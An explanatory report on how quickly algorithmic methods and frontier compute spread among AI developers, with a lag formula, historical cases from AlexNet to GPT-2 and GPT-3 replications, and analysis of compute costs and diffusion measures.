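# Do algorithmic ideas spread between AI developers faster than frontier compute?

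## What is being compared, and how each kind of spread is measured

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) improve their models mainly by using more computing power and by finding better methods for turning that power into a capable model. Both advantages are temporary. Rivals learn the methods by reading papers, hiring each other's engineers and working out how a finished product was built. They get more computing power by buying or renting chips, once they have the money, the electricity and a willing supplier. The speed of each process affects how long a leading company or country can stay ahead, and how much a government gains by restricting chip sales.

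Current AI models are neural networks, which in practice are very large sets of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, the network processes an example, and an algorithm compares its output with the desired one and adjusts the weights slightly. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the longest stage of training a leading model, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in shorter stages.

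Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run models. Researchers count it in chips or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on models and chips, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run, at about 5×10^26 operations. Frontier compute is the amount that the few best-equipped developers have at a given date, so it changes over time. *Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

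An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that gives a better model for the same compute. The method may involve how the network is designed, how it is trained or how the data is prepared. The usual measure of an insight is its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match the benefit. If a new way of filtering training text lets a developer use 10^25 operations to reach a level of performance that used to take 3×10^25, the gain is three. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by all the gains accumulated so far, which puts chips and ideas on one scale.

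One weakness of the scale is that it counts distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, like any other gain. Distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability several times over, but Epoch AI points out in an essay on software progress that it gives no access to levels above those the stronger models have already reached. It can therefore help a follower approach the leader, but can't help the leader move ahead in the same way.

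### Three claims in one

The claim that ideas spread faster than chips can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence for one to support another.

The claim that algorithmic ideas spread faster than frontier compute can mean three things. The first is that a follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after someone else, learns the leader's method some months late and obtains a matching quantity of chips even later. The second is that a developer with good enough methods can do without the chips. The third is that the spread of methods brings followers closer to the leader in what their models can do.

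The claim about arrival can hold while the other two fail. A university group may read a paper the day it appears but own only a thousandth of the chips needed to use it at full size. Substitution can also hold in a limited sense without narrowing the gap, because a new method that lets the follower reach last year's frontier on fewer chips can also be applied by the leader to a larger stock of chips. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on developers with little compute, the central condition for methods to help followers catch up is that they help followers more than leaders. Otherwise, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap".

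### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) formalize this point in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They write a model's performance p as a function of the number of operations b used to train it, p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the available algorithms. The number of operations depends on the dollars invested, i, so b = f_h(i), where f_h represents the price performance of the hardware. Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), and it rises over time for a given investment because both algorithms and hardware improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

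As efficiency improves, the investment needed to reach a given performance falls, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises for every developer, including the richest, which they call the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to the quantity of training data.

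The example in the 2023 paper has three kinds of actor: a large investor in compute, a secondary company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, then the individual. By then, the large investor has already reached capabilities that the other two cannot. Each capability spreads, but the actors reach the next one in the same order.

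This result rests on three simplifications, which Pilz and colleagues relax later in the paper. The first two understate the leader's advantage. They hold every actor's spending constant, although the largest developers have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, and they give all actors equal access to improvements, although leading companies now keep many of their methods secret. The third overstates it by assuming that actors use only models they have trained themselves. A small company can also rent access to a leading model or download an open-weight model, whose developer has released its trained parameters publicly.

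Followers do catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, because the access effect continues after the performance effect has run out. For example, programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a better-funded laboratory had almost nothing left to gain. But where the payoff comes from beating an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a very small remaining lead may still be worth a great deal.

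### A formula for the lag

The curves in this model have no specified slope, so they give the order of arrival but not the dates. The calculation below uses growth rates to get dates. It is this report's own and not a published result.

Suppose the leader's compute grows g-fold a year and better methods multiply the value of each operation a-fold a year. The leader's effective compute then grows (g·a)-fold a year. The follower has 1/k of the leader's compute at every date and learns each method d years late. Its stock of methods is therefore worth a^d times less than the leader's, and its effective compute is smaller by a factor of k·a^d. The lag, the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same level, is the time the leader needed to grow by that factor:

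(g·a)^lag = k·a^d

Taking logarithms gives

lag = (ln k + d·ln a) / ln(g·a)

The first term in the numerator comes from having fewer chips, and the second from learning methods late.

Ten is a reasonable value for k. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Half a year is a reasonable value for d because it is close to the seven months that, according to the same essay, a small academic team took to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A g of four is a little below the dashboard's fivefold figure. The value of a is by far the least certain. An older central estimate is three, while the estimate in Epoch AI's essay on software progress is about ten, with an 80 percent interval from two to fifty.

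| Compute gap k | Compute growth g | Gain from methods a | Delay d | Months from the compute gap | Months from late methods | Total lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 months | 11.1 | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 months | 7.5 | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 months | 10.2 | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 months | 13.7 | 3.3 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 months | 5.3 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
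| 10 | 4 | 3 | 24 months | 11.1 | 10.6 | 21.7 |

In the first row, a follower with less compute that learned every method on the same day as the leader would still trail by eleven months. A follower with equal compute that learned methods half a year late would trail by less than three months, because part of the leader's progress in that half year came from extra chips, which this follower also has. If methods improved faster, at tenfold a year, the lag from less compute would fall to seven and a half months and the lag from late methods would rise to nearly four.

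In the same example, methods arrive sooner than chips but don't make up for the shortage of chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips reaches the leader's present stock after ln 10 / ln 4 years, or about 20 months. The leader's methods reach that developer in six months, less than a third of the time, but the shortage of chips still accounts for four fifths of the lag. To cancel a tenfold shortage by methods alone, the follower would have to be ahead of the leader in methods by ln 10 / ln a years, where a is the factor by which methods improve each year. That lead is about 25 months if methods improve threefold a year and 12 months if they improve tenfold. The follower would need discoveries the leader does not have, because learning the leader's methods sooner can at most let it match the leader.

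All of this assumes steady growth, but growth has slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since, according to the Epoch AI dashboard. When growth slows for everyone, the same tenfold gap takes more months to cross, as the row with g at 2.5 shows. The formula also holds k fixed, but a leader that builds data centers faster than its rivals will pull away from them.

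The assumption that a method brings equal gains at every scale is stronger, and probably wrong. Some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, bring larger gains when more compute is used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of these. If a method quadruples the leader's effective compute but only doubles the follower's, the ratio between the two doubles once both have adopted it.

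Some methods may never reach other developers. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, split the performance of 809 language models into the effects of compute, progress shared across the field, the developer and the individual model. The developer accounted for at least 14 percent of the differences in performance. In the formula, a permanent secret worth a factor of two has the same effect as doubling k, which adds 3.3 months with the values in the first row.

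k and d are not really independent either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) stresses that researchers have to run experiments to develop a method and confirm that it works, and a developer with few chips can run fewer of them. Even a developer that fully understands a rival's method still has to complete a new training run, for which Epoch AI allows about three months. Part of the apparent delay in the spread of ideas is therefore due to a shortage of compute. Distillation and open-weight models have the opposite effect, because they give the follower results that it did not have the compute to produce. The formula is best used as a baseline. If a follower trails by much less than the formula predicts, it probably has some help that the formula leaves out, or has tuned its model to the tests.

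### What the measures record

The simplest measure of diffusion is the time from the leader's release to the first copy. It is concrete, and for early cases there is often nothing better. But it describes only the fastest follower, and it depends on a judgment about what counts as a match. The academic team mentioned above, for example, came close to AlphaFold 2 without equaling it. The count also starts at publication, though the leader may have been using the method for months by then. And a matching result does not prove copying, since two laboratories building on the same earlier work can reach the same idea independently.

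Another measure is how many developers could make a copy. Analysts usually approximate this by counting models above some threshold of training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 operations. Its median projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These figures cover "notable" models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. They omit models that companies never announce and include some others late. A model and any variants built from it by further training count as one entry, as with DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Coverage is thinner further from the frontier. When the report appeared, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them qualified as notable. The number of models can also differ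 from the number of capable developers, because one company may have several models and having enough chips does not guarantee the engineering skill to use them.

Analysts usually measure the spread of hardware by shares of the world's AI compute. Because chips differ, they convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These shares work well for comparing countries or data center owners, but they are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. Laboratories also divide their compute between serving customers, experiments and final training runs, and at MiniMax and Zhipu AI experiments take considerably more than the final runs. Peak speed also does not show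 how well an owner uses its chips.

The capability lag comes closest to what most people want to know. To measure it, an analyst takes the follower's best score today and finds when the leader first reached that score. A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is useful only briefly because models soon answer nearly all of it correctly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a score of the same type. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that on a cybersecurity version of the ECI, the best open-weight model of October 2026 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Measuring the lag this way understates it when the leader keeps its strongest model from outside testers or a follower tunes its model to the benchmarks. The lag also combines the effects of chips,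 methods and distillation in one number.

A follower can stay the same number of months behind the frontier while the capability gap its customers see widens. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem in steps before answering, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without that training. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of three points at the slower pace and seven at the faster one.

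In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) also distinguishes the calendar lag from the time a follower would need to catch a leader that stopped. Instead of a fixed delay d, Gan assumes that each month the follower absorbs a fixed fraction of the remaining capability gap, about 11 percent in the worked example, and adds its own research. The follower absorbs less as the gap shrinks, so one that starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader needs twelve months to draw level with a halted leader. With the leader's compute, it needs 4.4 months. Gan fitted these values to a scenario, so they are not estimates for any real pair of countries, but it is plausible that a developer relying mainly on other developers' ideas slows down as it catches up with them.

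Whether the gap narrows can depend on which score is used. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers on small budgets will end up close to the frontier, because each further multiplication of compute improves a model's predictions less. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the same three and their co-authors worked out when this holds. They compared a developer that raises its spending exponentially with one that spends a constant amount and gains only from cheaper hardware and shared methods. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally shrinks to zero only if the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and the common measures of this kind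 grow faster than that.

The lag in months, meanwhile, keeps growing. In the first row of the table, the leader's effective compute rises twelvefold a year. A follower on a fixed budget might get the same threefold yearly gain from methods without delay, and also benefit from the 49 percent a year by which chips have become better value. By the same arithmetic as before, that follower would fall nearly five months further behind every year, even as its percentage score on any fixed test approached the leader's. The same has already happened in chess. A cheap smartphone now defeats the world champion, so the developer's budget no longer matters in games against people, but more compute may keep raising ratings in games between programs for a long time.

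## 2012 to 2019: open papers and chips anyone could buy

For most of the 2010s, AI laboratories published their methods as soon as they had results, and a researcher could run a competitive experiment on graphics cards (GPUs) made for video games. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of neural network research. The network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. A variant won that year's ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

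Other groups already had most of what they needed to build a network like AlexNet. The ImageNet photographs had been available since 2009, and in 2011 a Swiss laboratory had won four smaller image recognition contests with a GPU-trained network called DanNet. Krizhevsky and his co-authors also published their code for running such networks on GPUs. The exact program behind the 2012 result stayed private until March 2025, when the Computer History Museum released it after five years of negotiation with Google, according to Hsu (2025) in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Programmers rebuilt the network from the paper, so the missing program did little to slow them down. Hsu reports that the share of leading computer vision papers using neural networks rose from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

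### How quickly four ideas spread

Four later ideas are still in wide use, and each has a clear date of publication.

Kingma and Ba (2014) proposed Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. It sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately, based on running averages of that weight's recent gradients, which indicate how changing the weight would affect the error. The rule is easy to program and usually needs little tuning.

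Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalization in 2015. It rescales the signals inside a network so that their average and spread stay steady from one batch of examples to the next. Developers can then make larger adjustments to the network at each training step and train it faster.

Residual networks, from Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, have shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Each layer only has to learn a correction to its input, which makes it possible to train networks more than a hundred layers deep.

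Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, which relates every word in a passage directly to the others instead of reading them one after another. This design suits chips that do many calculations at once, and nearly all current language models are based on it.

| Idea | First paper | First widely available code | Early notable use by another group | Months from paper to outside use |
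|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | December 2014 | Pseudocode in the paper | DeepMind's image generator DRAW, February 2015 | 2 |
| Batch normalization | February 2015 | Google's TensorFlow, November 2015, if not earlier | Microsoft's residual networks, December 2015 | 10 |
| Residual networks | December 2015 | Facebook's rebuilt version, February 2016 | Google's Inception-ResNet, February 2016 | 2 |
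| Transformer | June 2017 | Google's Tensor2Tensor, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT, June 2018 | 12 |

Code followed the paper by nine months at most for batch normalization, two months for residual networks and about a week for the Transformer. The delays before outside use are upper limits, because they depend on which uses count as notable. Researchers at Salesforce, for example, published work building on the Transformer in November 2017, five months after the paper. The delays also include the time the second group needed to design, run and write up a project, so learning the method must have taken less time. But these are four of the most successful ideas of the decade, and an average method probably spread more slowly or not at all.

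Rival companies built on each other's work without any agreement to share it. Microsoft's residual networks used Google's batch normalization, and Google's Transformer used Microsoft's residual connections and was trained with the Adam optimizer.

### Buying one chip and buying thousands

The hardware for ordinary experiments spread even faster than the methods. A student could buy a new Nvidia card on the same day as an engineer at Google. The two cards used to train AlexNet had a combined launch price of about $1,000.

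| Nvidia generation | Example of a retail card | On sale | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | GTX 580 | November 2010 | $499 |
| Kepler | GTX 680 | March 2012 | $499 |
| Maxwell | GTX 980 | September 2014 | $549 |
| Pascal | GTX 1080 | May 2016 | $599 |
| Volta | Titan V | December 2017 | $2,999 |
| Turing | RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | $999 |

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, were the main exception. Google began using them in its own data centers in 2015 and announced them publicly a year later. The first generation could only run models that had already been trained. Google announced a second generation, which could also train models, in May 2017 and began renting it to outsiders in February 2018, at $6.50 an hour for a device with four chips. Outsiders could therefore first train models on TPUs nine months after Google announced the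 second generation and almost three years after it began using the first.

A developer who could buy a few retail cards still lacked frontier compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018. In 2016 Nvidia began selling the DGX-1, a server with eight of its data center chips, for $129,000, and the largest experiments needed many of these servers.

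### What better methods saved

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how much of the decade's progress came from methods alone. They used AlexNet's accuracy as a fixed target, which required the right label to be among a network's first five guesses for 79.1 percent of the images. They then trained later networks, mostly from open-source versions with the suggested settings, and counted the passes through the training images each needed to reach the target. To calculate the compute required, they multiplied the number of passes by the images per pass and the operations per image.

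By May 2019, the most efficient network, Google's EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes and used half as many operations in each. The compute required had halved every 16 months on average. At the pace of Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor density every two years, chips improved about 11-fold over the same seven years. Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalization and residual connections with part of the gain. Gains in other tasks were faster. In English-to-French translation, the Transformer beat a three-year-old system with 61 times less training compute, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI and Efficiency* (2020).

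The 44-fold figure is less reliable than it looks. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule by which the step size shrinks during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) identified a bigger problem, which is that the measured rate of progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether the accuracy target was easy or hard. Their own method fits a statistical model to published results instead of fixing one target, and it gives a halving time of nine months, with a 95 percent interval from four to 25. OpenAI's estimate of 16 months falls inside that range, so the two estimates are compatible,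 but neither is precise.

Even the fastest of these rates is far below the growth rate of the largest training runs. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments rose 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, combining a 300,000-fold increase in operations with a 25-fold gain from better methods. If price performance had kept to Moore's law, a laboratory with a flat budget and free access to every published method would have had the same 25-fold gain and perhaps eight times more computing power, a 200-fold increase in effective compute. The gap between that laboratory and the largest experiments would still have widened by a factor of 37,500.

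### Universities fall behind

Universities were the developers most likely to be in that position. They produced the largest number of notable models each year until 2014, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and counted a model as large if its compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories built about 65 percent of the large models in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent by the early 2020s. Companies working alone built 81 percent of the large models from 2022.

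The difference was much smaller in everyday research. Among papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry authors reported hardware about five times more powerful than academic teams did. Many company projects ran on hardware that a university could also afford, but about 30 percent of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics.

Conference records from the 2010s also support this. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They used conferences outside AI, which neural networks had barely affected, to estimate how many AI papers each type of institution would have published without the 2012 breakthrough. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers per AI conference per year than estimated, and the world's top 50 universities published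 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

Ahmed and Wahed analyzed the papers' wording and blame unequal access to compute for part of this divergence. That part of their argument is weaker, because the same firms also had private data and could offer salaries that universities could not match. Ahmed and Wahed also note that nobody fully understood why neural networks worked, so much of the skill of training them came from experience and never appeared in papers. A shortage of experienced people therefore slows the spread of methods even when every paper is free.

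Academic researchers partly got around the shortage of compute by studying models that companies had already trained. Google released the weights of its language model BERT in 2018. Besiroglu and colleagues found that 20 NeurIPS papers studied or used BERT-family models in 2019, and 65 did in 2021.

### GPT-2: a laboratory holds back

OpenAI broke with the habit of immediate release on February 14, 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it announced GPT-2, a Transformer with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it did so because people might use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing.

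OpenAI did not expect secrecy to last. It acknowledged in the announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. It released GPT-2 in steps: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI justified the May release partly by noting that many others could already train a model of that quality. In its August update, it mentioned conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), conceded that secrecy could not work once the method and a smaller model were public.

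One early attempt to copy GPT-2 had enough compute but lacked some information. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, built a 1.5-billion-parameter version by early June, less than four months after OpenAI announced the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), Leahy says that a Google program for researchers provided more TPUs, free of charge, whenever the project needed them, and that the resulting cluster was more powerful than the machine OpenAI had used. The work took about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of Leahy's own money.

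But the copy performed poorly. The usual measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of words that remain likely candidates at each step, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109.5, according to Leahy's *Addendum* (2019). On two other tests, the copy's perplexity was two to six times as high as GPT-2's. OpenAI had not published its training code, and Leahy had guessed at several settings and used a different rule for adjusting the weights because Adam needed too much memory. Leahy blamed such differences for the result and decided not to release the model.

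Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modeling, made a better copy. On August 22, 2019, six months after the announcement, they released their 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost of training at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google again provided. They rebuilt the training data as OpenAI had, by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the training code, they adapted Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and left most of its settings unchanged. Reusing those settings probably spared them the guesswork that had spoiled Leahy's copy.

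By their own assessment, Gokaslan and Cohen's model had perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets, but they could not check every detail because OpenAI did not answer their questions. Their training data stayed in use longer than the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset became the most downloaded on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, with about 1.2 million downloads in February 2023.

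The public had a full-size copy about two and a half months before OpenAI released the original. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made the withholding pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research alliance, called the staged release a useful experiment. Delaying access by six months may be worth something even if a copy is inevitable. Nvidia, which had its own chips, took no longer than the students to train a larger model. By August 2019 it had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. The students had depended on a gift of $50,000 in computing time, which would have covered little of the cost of copying GPT-3. OpenAI announced that model the following year, with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

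## 2020 to 2022: copying GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. Like GPT-2, it was a Transformer that predicted the next word, but it had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1×10^23 operations to train. The paper gave the design and the main training settings. OpenAI kept the weights and training software private, and outsiders could use the model only through an online interface. Anyone who wanted to build a similar model therefore knew most of the method but had to find the compute.

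*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report by Ben Cottier for the research organization Rethink Priorities, is the most detailed account of who copied GPT-3. Cottier spent about 500 hours on it, using public documents and interviews or emails with about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had helped develop large language models. The report covers nine models in depth, including GPT-3.

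### What counted as a copy

The companion article *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines a "GPT-3-like model" as a next-word predictor that uses all its parameters for every word. Its training must also have used at least 10^23 operations, about a third of GPT-3's total, and a suitable amount of text for its size. Seven of the nine models qualify. PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and Chinese research institutes, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, do not, and both were clearly weaker than GPT-3.

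Cottier distinguishes four mechanisms by which such a model can spread:

- Open publication means that the developer releases the model or allows someone else to.
- Replication means training a new model from scratch with an identical architecture and ending up within 2 percent of the original on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research means making a small change to a known method and getting a comparable or better result.
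- Multiple discovery means that two developers reach the same result independently.

The study leaves out leaks and theft because Cottier found no sign that they had played a part.

Until May 2022, GPT-3-like models spread almost entirely through incremental research. Developers produced nine such models by changing something about GPT-3, such as the size, the language or the balance between parameters and training text, and none of those developers made the weights widely available. An exact copy brings a company little attention, and a Korean or Chinese company had more use for a model in its own language. The table lists some of the models. Several of the training end dates are Cottier's estimates.

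| Model | Developer | End of training | Announcement | Compared with GPT-3 | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | October 2019 | May 2020 | – | Not released |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better | Not released |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup | June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar | Not released |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | Better | Not released |
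| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar | Researchers, on application |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | July 2022 | July 2022 | Similar | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | Mid-2022 | August 2022 | Probably better | On application |

DeepMind finished training a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Seven months is the usual figure for the first follower's lag, but it compares an announcement with the end of a training run. The lag was 14 months between the ends of the two training runs and 19 months between the two announcements.

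The first successful explicit replication, OPT-175B, came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, though the true lag may be longer. Cottier accepted OPT-175B as a replication because it scored about 2 percent lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, right at the limit for acceptance. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall.

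EleutherAI made the only other explicit attempt in the study. The group formed in July 2020 to build a public copy of GPT-3, and its largest model by 2022 had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Cottier calls this a failure and blames a shortage of chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent EleutherAI its chips for free but had a limited budget and trouble buying more. People close to EleutherAI have objected that the group chose not to build a full-size copy. Both accounts could be true, since a group that relies on donated chips has to choose projects that fit the supply. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the 20-billion-parameter model, told Cottier that the team could probably have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, and later put the chance that it had the necessary skill at 40 to 50 percent. But if the objection is right, the study contains no failed replication, only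 one full-size attempt that roughly succeeded.

### Why the second copy was cheaper

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 (90 percent confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. The estimates rise to $49 million and $6 million when experiments and failed runs are included. Meta also needed a smaller core team, 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

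Newer chips probably explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 and Meta used its successor, the A100. In 2022 Google Cloud rented out both at similar prices, but the A100 had 2.5 times the peak speed. It also had more than twice the memory, so a large model fitted on fewer chips. Cottier estimates that the A100 could be up to six times as efficient for this work. All other causes together would then account for a factor of only 1.2, or 2.8 if the A100's advantage was limited to its peak speed.

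Better software is one of those other causes. Meta reported using 47 percent of its chips' peak speed, compared with 21 percent for OpenAI. Some of that improvement came from the A100's larger memory, and some from better ways of dividing a model among many chips. Nvidia had published such methods in April 2021, along with Megatron-LM, a free program that applied them. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience built on that program.

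Published knowledge reduced the time and effort of replication more than the compute. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves about 8 percent of the total compute cost of replicating it. Copying GPT-3's settings saved EleutherAI about a month of tests. The lack of ready-made training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, because Meta had more engineers. These figures are educated guesses with wide ranges, but even the upper estimate for training settings, 20 percent, is much smaller than a sevenfold fall.

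One published method did cut the compute itself, but it came too late for OPT-175B. In March 2022, two months after Meta finished training, DeepMind introduced Chinchilla, a model it had designed using a new formula for a language model's prediction error L:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. Training takes about 6·N·D operations. With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.06 and the text term is 0.25, so much more of its predicted error came from having too little text than from having too few parameters. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would have the same predicted error but need 1.05×10^23 operations, a third of what GPT-3 used.

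EleutherAI could train a model of that size. By December 2022, Cottier thought the group could match GPT-3 if it collected enough text. Here a new method substituted for chips, but only to reach a level OpenAI had passed three years earlier.

### Compute first, skill second

Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model. OpenAI's paper left no major method to discover, and the training text came mostly from public web pages. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. Cottier is 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model from the first two years after GPT-3 came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. No university, independent group or government laboratory had built such a model alone.

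The cases with outside help support the same conclusion. French research agencies gave BigScience about €3 million for computing time to train BLOOM, and the startup Zhipu AI supplied the chips for GLM-130B. PanGu-alpha had 200 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, less than a seventh as many as GPT-3. A shortage of money for computing is one likely reason, though Cottier thinks a deadline or a technical fault is equally plausible.

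Engineering skill comes second. A model of this size has to run on hundreds of chips at once, and engineers must keep them busy, notice when training goes wrong and fix it. Researchers told Cottier that universities struggled to hire people for this work, which differs from ordinary doctoral research. Cottier estimates that a team needed at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more.

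More money for compute could make up for some of that skill. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with about $2 million for compute, because the team would have needed cheap access to its own chips and very few failed runs. With $10 million, four people with two years of combined experience might have managed it, since they could afford to waste more compute.

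The ranking is plausible, but the cost comparison supports it only weakly, because a team's salaries may be a small part of the budget even when the right people are almost impossible to hire. The survey also misses developers that could have paid for a GPT-3 copy but didn't want to. Meta, for example, could have afforded even GPT-3's estimated $49 million in 2020, so the price of compute alone can't explain why its copy took until 2022.

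### What DeepMind and Google were missing

DeepMind and Google had enough chips, engineers and text to build a GPT-3-like model before OpenAI did, so the price of compute does not explain their delay either. Cottier concludes that they were not yet convinced of how useful such models would be, or of how predictably they would improve with size. OpenAI had published evidence of predictable improvement in January 2020, in a paper showing that a language model's error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and parameters grow. GPT-3 then showed that this trend continued in a larger model and that the model was useful.

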